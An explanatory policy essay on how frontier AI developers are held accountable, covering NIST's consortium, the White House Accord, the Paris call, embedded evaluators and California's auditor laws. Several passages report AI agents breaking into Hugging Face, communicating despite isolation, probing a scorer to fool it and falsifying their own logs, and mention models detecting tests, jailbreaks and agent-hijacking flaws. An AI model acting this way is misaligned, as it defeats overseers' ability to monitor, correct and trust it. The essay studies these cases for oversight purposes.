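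A successful applicant normally signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a type of contract that US law has let federal laboratories make since 1986. The two sides agree on the research and what each will contribute. The laboratory can provide staff, buildings, equipment and know-how, but it cannot pay the partner, who can provide the same things as well as money. The law protects trade secrets that the partner hands over and lets the laboratory keep some results confidential for up to five years. The government also gets a licence to use inventions that the partner's employees make under the agreement.

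NIST expects members of this consortium to contribute expertise in at least one of several fields, such as security flaws, testing methods, psychometrics and economic analysis. It also expects them to contribute models, data or products, support for the consortium's computing and other infrastructure, and space for workshops. NIST gives the contract template only to qualified applicants, so outsiders cannot read exactly what each member must contribute or what NIST may do if a member contributes nothing.

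The contract must name everyone who takes part on a member's behalf, even those who help informally or briefly. New recruits cannot take part until NIST returns a signed amendment naming them. This is tedious, but it bears directly on what Thompson called the problem of many hands. If a test the consortium helped design later missed a danger, NIST would at least have a list of who had been authorised to work on it.

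Other terms make public criticism harder. NIST holds members to its approved wording about the consortium and asks them to send it opinion articles for clearance. A member that thought the consortium was wasting its time could tell NIST but would have trouble saying so in a newspaper.

NIST says the consortium's predecessor brought together more than 280 organisations. They are a mixed group. NIST's membership list includes Amazon, Anthropic and Apple alongside Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and also Boeing, the Bank Policy Institute and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. The consortium is far more diverse than the FMF, which on Grant and Keohane's reasoning should make collusion less likely. With so many members, though, most of the work has to happen in smaller groups. NIST has set up six:

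- The Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft group writes early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its purpose. The drafts then go to private standards bodies.
- The Annotation for AI Risks and Validity group supports a set of tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in a NIST programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI.
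- The Evaluation and Measurement Methods group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
- The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It studies false information, leaks of sensitive data, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models that intelligence analysts might use.
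- The Documentation Cards group prepares standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The Chemical and Biological Security group, which NIST is restarting, shares methods for measuring AI's effect on those two kinds of risk.

NIST may also form separate groups for national-security research. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, NIST alone would decide who joined those groups, and extra security requirements would apply.

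None of the six groups is responsible for deciding whether a member's model is safe enough to release. The contract's approved public statement, as NIST gives it, includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Members therefore answer to NIST for their part in shared research, and a developer could be an excellent member while releasing a dangerous model. The consortium can contribute to accountability indirectly, by producing tests and templates that others later use to question a developer. Those questions are harder to dismiss if the developer helped write the test.

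### CAISI's agreements with single developers

MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* notes that CAISI is the part of NIST that tests frontier models. CAISI does this under agreements with individual developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to share models for testing before and after release.

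Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that the full text was not public. The announcement did not explain which findings would call for action or what would happen if a company ignored them. The companies had no duty to disclose safety problems publicly. Haven expected the institute to publish tools and results, as NIST usually does, while taking care over trade secrets and national security.

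Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given testers at CAISI and its British counterpart early versions of its safeguards, models with the safeguards removed, and internal documents about known weaknesses. That is much more than an ordinary customer gets, and more than the FMF's published rules require members to show one another. But Anthropic chose to provide this access, and another developer might not.

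The institute has also published results jointly with the British institute, reporting on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later. The Claude report covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. It disclosed that the US testers had got round the safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks. Both reports came out after the companies had released the models, too late for a customer or legislator to ask whether the release should wait. Because the agreements' text was not public, outsiders also could not tell whether a developer could have blocked or edited a report.

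A 2025 case described by OpenAI supports the argument for testing without command. CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. By combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, they could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, although nobody had ordered it to. But the flaws were inexpensive to fix and endangered OpenAI's own customers, so it had every reason to act. A finding that called for a three-month delay would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

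### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 places more demands on a company's internal management than the NIST consortium does. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* give its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is therefore the same document that Londono (2026) discussed in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono considered it a positive step in many ways, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

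President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. They agreed that each company would put in place four layers of control:

1. Internal controls would monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They would cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and would ensure that models do not hack into or access other systems in unintended ways.
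2. An internal team would check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors would receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and would ensure that the company fixes what they find.

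In the passages reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories "believe" that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and add that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Some newspapers used stronger wording that made the accord sound like a statute, writing that it "requires" or "mandates" the steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

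The wording of the third layer limits what an audit can achieve. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring to catch only the crudest hacking attempts by its own model. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended while the model carries out subtler attacks.

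The fourth layer is weaker in companies that one person controls. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he has the final say over who sits on its board. An independent committee there could embarrass him but might struggle to overrule him.

### What the December deadlines settle

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA reported the deadlines that the White House announced afterwards:

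| Deadline | What is due | Wording as reported | What an outsider could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" | The auditor's name and starting date |
| 31 December 2026 | An announcement of a process for introducing internal controls | "Agreed" | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls | "Committed" | A copy of the standards |
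| 31 January 2027 | A meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" | The date of the meeting |

A promise to hire an auditor is almost impossible to break if it has no date, because the company can keep saying that it is still looking. Once the company accepts a deadline of 31 December, anyone who can find out whether it has signed a contract with an auditor can tell on 1 January whether it kept its promise. The deadline also gives officials a routine reason to call. If six companies share the deadline, officials can compare them on the same day, and a company that is late has to explain why the other five were on time.

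A company can meet a deadline without doing good work. It could meet the first one by hiring a small firm for two weeks and giving it very little access. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, noted that the document establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who measure different things, and readers could not compare the results.

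The order of the dates is also awkward. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no agreed minimum to audit against. The board committees are due to meet by the day the standards are due, which leaves little or no time to see how a company performs under the standards. The companies could also meet three of the four deadlines without publishing anything, because they agreed to announce only the process for introducing controls.

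Governments have tried a deadline on AI companies before. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies promised to publish their policies for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies that had published such a policy. One of them, xAI, had produced only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date too, and published one in August. The dates made xAI's lateness easy to see, but no government penalised it. Most of the companies published something, which is more than sceptics of voluntary promises might have expected, although the count does not measure how demanding the policies were.

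### The Paris call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened a wider group on 9 November 2026, mostly by video. The group produced the Paris call for AI safety and security, a pledge that states and companies signed together. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Four civil-society groups and research institutes also signed.

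The signatories promised more openness than the White House Accord does. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, drawing on an existing international network of government testing bodies. They will focus particularly on malicious use and on people losing control of a system, and will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. Developers also promised to tell the public about their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and create ways to shut them down.

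Governments took on duties of their own under the Paris call. They plan to open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks, and they promised to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. Governments and the companies that signed can therefore ask each other what they have done. The passages of the White House Accord that newspapers have quoted assign all four layers of control to the companies.

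The Paris call is weaker on timing. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or sanctions. Nobody can yet show that a signatory has broken the promise to build a public repository, just as nobody could show before 3 December that the promise to hire an auditor had been broken.

Several important parties stayed out. BetaKit reported that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. The call remains open to new signatures. The United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, but are missing from its list of signatories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined the call. The list of participants included no official European Union representative, even though the EU makes many of the rules that bind European companies. Among AI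 companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris call and the White House Accord.

If a government can only invite, its absence from another government's initiative matters a great deal. A Canadian official who wants to know how Google tests its models cannot point to Google's signature in Paris. Macron's group can still produce a common format for test results that Google later finds convenient to use, but that influence would be slower and less certain.

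### When the government changes

Critics worry most that a convener's priorities change with its government. A regulator keeps its statutory duties until the legislature amends them, but a new administration can quickly withdraw an invitation. NIST warns that the consortium's activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". NIST's *Federal Register Notice* of 2023 founded the consortium to support "safe and trustworthy" AI. A broader purpose, including innovation and adoption, replaced this in May 2026. By October NIST was inviting organisations to help measure "super intelligence", after an executive order had directed agencies to prefer that term to "artificial intelligence".

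The consortium, which began work in January 2024, also went quiet for a time, and in mid-2026 NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* criticized the agency for not publishing records of the group's meetings, goals or achievements. Without them, outsiders cannot see which projects the new leadership stopped, which makes a change of direction harder to judge.

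The voluntary commitments that companies made to President Biden starting in July 2023 also went through a change of government. After Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. It reported in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* that only some clearly said yes, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Their silence does not show that they had abandoned their commitments, and companies had made progress on several of them, such as testing their models for weaknesses. But the president who had collected the promises was about to be replaced by one who had vowed to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

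Defenders of government conveners can reasonably reply that much of what a convener builds can outlast the people who built it. The consortium kept its members through the change of administration, and the chemical and biological group is coming back. Once NIST sends a draft standard to a private standards body, that body can continue the work even if federal priorities change. Companies can also belong to several arrangements at once, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, so their obligations elsewhere can continue if one government loses interest. Changes in priorities after an election partly reflect the democratic control that Bovens counted among the purposes of accountability. The public doesn't vote on the priorities of an industry body, which can change too.

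This answer is more convincing for research than for pressure on a particular company. Scientists can keep using a good test for biological risk under any president. But a signatory that misses its January 2027 deadline will face awkward questions from the White House only if officials there still care about the accord.

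## The case for answering to independent evaluators

Some people would rather have developers answer to independent evaluators than to competitors or officials. They argue that a company is a poor judge of its own models, because the staff who might report a problem work for managers who want to release the product. A rival that relies on the company for warnings about new attacks may go easy on it, and if a rival condemns the company's model, customers may suspect that it only wants their business. An outside evaluator has no competing model to sell, so on this view it should get real access, question the developer and publish what it finds.

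Suppose the developer that released its model before testing it for biological risks later claims to have run some informal tests in time. Its rivals cannot check this, but an evaluator working inside the company could open the test logs, compare their dates with the release date and ask the engineers about any gap. The evaluator could not withdraw the model, and any consequences would be left to those who read its report, so this would be diagonal accountability in Bovens's sense.

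Access also matters because tests of a finished model are becoming less reliable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported evaluators' worries that models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour to pass. Records of a model's behaviour during training, or during use by the company's own staff, may reveal conduct that a test would miss. Even then the evidence has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings researchers had tested. He nevertheless thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

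### Who does the evaluating

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) also concentrates on the risk of losing control of AI. It tests models, reviews companies' safety methods and investigates incidents. The Decoder reported that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies involving misbehavior by agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

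Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. According to *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores in February 2026 on tasks measuring its ability to sabotage AI research. That month, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Refusing to vouch for a model is one of the few ways an evaluator can apply pressure by itself, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment.

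The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group for evaluators, chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit research lab. It publishes AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions" that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. They use it to disclose how much time and access they had and whether they have conflicts of interest. The forum cannot make developers meet these conditions, but it can make poor conditions easier to see. NPR described one such disclosure by SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release but gave it four. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

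The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how outsiders should audit AI companies. It favours a scale of "assurance levels" to show readers how much they can conclude from a particular audit. An auditor who has tested one model for a week should not appear to have vouched for the whole company. AVERI also wants audits to cover the company as well as its products, including its information security, safety decisions and the models that only its own staff use.

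The head of another non-profit told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this kind of work. Developers therefore have few qualified evaluators to choose from, and the evaluators have even fewer frontier developers to study.

### Five parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and tightly bound in another, so it helps to ask five separate questions.

If a developer chooses its own evaluator, it may never again choose one that writes a harsh report. It may also vet the evaluator's staff. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Companies have a serious reason to do this, since they fear that an evaluator's staff could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators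 find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But a company could also use this power to exclude critics.

Letting someone other than the company choose the evaluator would not remove every tie between evaluators and AI companies. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers.

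A basic evaluation might cover only the model that customers will use. An evaluator with more access can study unreleased models, training data and internal incident records. It may also see raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Interviews with staff are valuable because an outside evaluator may not know which documents to request.

A company can ask an evaluator to remove evidence from a report without disputing its conclusions. In 2025, METR reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test its gpt-oss models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, saying the draft was confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI followed up on its advice to set clearer criteria. METR (2025) disclosed the edit and reported that its conclusions had not changed,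 but readers lost some of the evidence about whether OpenAI had acted on that advice.

A developer may never need to cancel an evaluator's contract, because most engagements are short. It can instead let the agreement expire, offer fewer days next time or answer requests for data more slowly. An evaluator can also leave, but it then loses its access.

Independent evaluators may not be free to publish everything they find. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The researchers worked under escort, on devices that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. CNA reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they had been free to do so in some earlier work. Readers of such a summary cannot tell whether a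 missing detail was trivial or damaging.

### One case in full: the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not instructed them to do this. After OpenAI disclosed its role, METR publicly urged AI companies to log incidents like this one and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation.

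OpenAI brought METR in while its own investigation was still under way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team consisted of two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher contracted to METR. The visit to OpenAI was originally planned for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about its data, and again on 15 and 16 August, when it provided more complete records.

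The extra time improved the report. The investigators had thought that a word used throughout the agents' messages was the name of a project phase. On their last visit, they learned that it usually referred to one agent, which had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. OpenAI staff answered questions and collected further data on request. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

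METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had managed to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had at first reported that its agents broke in to steal the test solutions, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified entries, all of them minor, which is awkward for any company that relies on such records to supervise its agents.

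The investigators could not examine everything that mattered:

- OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This left out related incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.
- OpenAI's conduct of its investigation and its plans for preventing another incident were out of scope. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check the claims in it.
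- The records were incomplete, and there were too many for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

METR could therefore tell the public a lot about what the agents did, but much less about whether OpenAI's managers had been careless or had fixed the problem. The investigation is strong evidence that outsiders can add to what a company reports about an incident, but weaker evidence that they can hold the company to account, since that would mean judging the decisions of the people who ran it.

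OpenAI also had considerable influence over the text. It could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR reported that, except where it had noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

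METR disclosed in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. The disclosure is unusually candid, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

### The September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which AI companies would host embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the evaluators' job would include checking whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments. That goes further than testing a model, and it would cover the kind of question that METR could not examine in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators,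 and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to match the commitment.

Anthropic soon named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said that embedded evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. That access sounds much closer to an employee's than what METR had during its six days at OpenAI.

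Accenture formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and promotes Anthropic's products to other companies, so an unfavourable report on Anthropic could hurt a business in which both have a stake. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic conceded that there were no settled standards yet for access, reporting or funding. It was paying Accenture directly while discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund themselves.

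Anthropic has also worked with METR, which was investigating Anthropic's security incidents in October. In November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development.

OpenAI published its own approach on 22 September. It named four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a promise, because attackers can't exploit it.

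### The October dismissals

By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

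Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, and called the stated grounds a pretext. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups would now fear for their jobs. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to remain committed to outside researchers and to open discussion with them.

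OpenAI rejected this account. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October its research leaders added that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They declined to argue the individual cases in public.

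Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might help an evaluator and break a confidentiality rule in the same conversation. Whoever is right, other employees may have become more cautious, because an engineer who does not know exactly what the three did wrong has a reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

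Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four embedded assessors, alongside Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Duration | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
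| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Unknown | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, from early December | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
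| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unknown | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of these terms are better than those of the summer pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's description of its agreement, under which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights, meaning rights to tell readers about the conditions and limits of the work.

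The rule on interviews is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check. Apollo cannot publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the team's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. If the assessors hear from employees whom OpenAI has not approved, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

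These arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee can notice an argument in a group chat or ask a colleague on another team an awkward question. thezvi objected that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a check that was central to Amodei's proposal.

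OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI has not yet fulfilled the September pledge, but it calls this a first phase, so concluding that it has abandoned the pledge would be premature.

### If the invitation can be withdrawn

Critics object that a developer can withdraw access it was never obliged to give. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants a law that requires outside evaluations and sets out how extensive they must be. The possibility of losing access can also lead evaluators to soften a report before anyone threatens to withdraw that access, as METR's footnote suggests.

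One way evaluators can respond is to make a withdrawal visible. Transluce says it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, so outsiders can ask why if it never happens or OpenAI narrows it.

Transluce can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive all the findings unredacted. The committee sits above the managers who decide on access, so those managers could not quietly suppress a serious finding. But the committee is part of the organisation under assessment, and the public would have to trust it to act.

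OpenAI has another reason to continue the assessments. It presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If it dismissed every assessor, it would have to explain that to the government as well. But the accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could replace a demanding one with a more lenient one and still meet that commitment.

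Supporters can also point out that a company cannot take back what the public has learned. The Hugging Face report would remain useful even if METR never entered OpenAI again. Likewise, OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards during the summer pilot, though CNA reported that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Evaluators might gain more bargaining power by agreeing on minimum terms for their work, with AEF-1 as a starting point. This would work only if most of the respected evaluators refused to accept less, because a developer could otherwise hire one that did. If an evaluator turned down the work, the public would also not learn what that evaluator might have discovered, which is a strong reason to accept imperfect access and disclose its limits.

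Even permanent access would not guarantee that a developer acts on evaluators' findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, including a duty to fix the deficiencies testers find. OpenAI reportedly backs a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Under such a law, a developer could no longer refuse to have evaluators, though it could still argue about which ones to admit and what to show them.

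## Objections from those who want binding law and those who fear a cartel

Kokotajlo's call for a law on outside evaluations is part of a wider objection to voluntary consortia, which is that a duty a company can abandon is not really a duty. Other critics fear that if the leading developers write safety rules together, the rules will mostly protect those developers from competitors.

### A duty that a company can leave

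A safety promise matters most when a developer has a strong reason to break it. Suppose one of the five developers finds, a week before a planned launch, that its new model gives real help with a biological weapon and that the repair will take four months. It may have kept its promises for two years, but doing so required little sacrifice, so its record is weak evidence of what it will do now. It can leave the consortium, or stay and claim that the promise never covered this case. The other members would learn whether they could rely on the promise only when they needed it most.

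A law requiring all five developers to wait for their test results before release would also keep a careless developer from gaining an advantage by releasing early. This helps explain why some developers ask for such a law.

Defenders of voluntary bodies can answer that members have a reason to stay, because customers and officials will notice if they leave, and that nuclear operators have stayed in INPO for decades. But an insurer and a federal regulator back INPO, so people who want binding law can reasonably cite it as evidence for their own position.

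### California's auditor laws

California's Senate Bill 53 has required AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents since 2025. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

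According to a California Assembly committee analysis written before SB 813 became law, a new state commission would write two sets of standards under the bill. The minimum standards would cover whether a model meets California's legal requirements, and the advanced standards would cover whether it goes well beyond them. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors or ending their registration, and criteria for designating qualified auditors as independent verification organisations.

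An auditor that did poor work could lose its registration. The AI Evaluator Forum has no comparable power over evaluators that fall short of its voluntary standard, AEF-1. But the two laws regulate auditors more than developers. In November, Newsom's advisers were still recommending that the state make independent testing compulsory, so developers can apparently still choose not to have an auditor.

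### What the California panel proposed

On 18 November 2026 Newsom presented an 85-page plan, drawn up with help from four outside experts: former White House staff Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, and professors Rob Reich and Gillian Hadfield. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), he also offered it as a template for federal regulation. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, has a mixed record on the subject because he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill before signing SB 53.

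The panel wants California to license auditors and to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives an example of the problem this is meant to solve. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can continue the work.

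Who assigns the auditor matters because a developer that can choose its own can pick one that will pass its model. Suppose three auditors are qualified to assess a model and two of them would fail it. A developer that knows this would hire the third and pass every time. If the state picked an auditor at random, the model would fail two times out of three. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the problem to credit ratings in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

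Having the state assign auditors also has a drawback. An auditor that stays with one developer for years learns where the company keeps its records and which managers to question, and a newly assigned auditor has to start over. The state would have to decide how long each assignment should last.

Licensed auditors would also have stronger rights than evaluators have had at OpenAI. The table's information about the proposals comes from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* and Jefferson Public Radio.

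| Question | Voluntary evaluation | California proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Usually the developer | The developer, from a licensed list, or possibly the state |
| What can the evaluator see? | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Enough of the model to carry out continuing assessments |
| Who gets the full findings? | The developer, and anyone it agrees to include | State regulators, without redactions |
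| Who can halt a dangerous model? | The developer | The state, in an emergency |

State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

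Several other proposals would give the state more information. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. They would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design new AI. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

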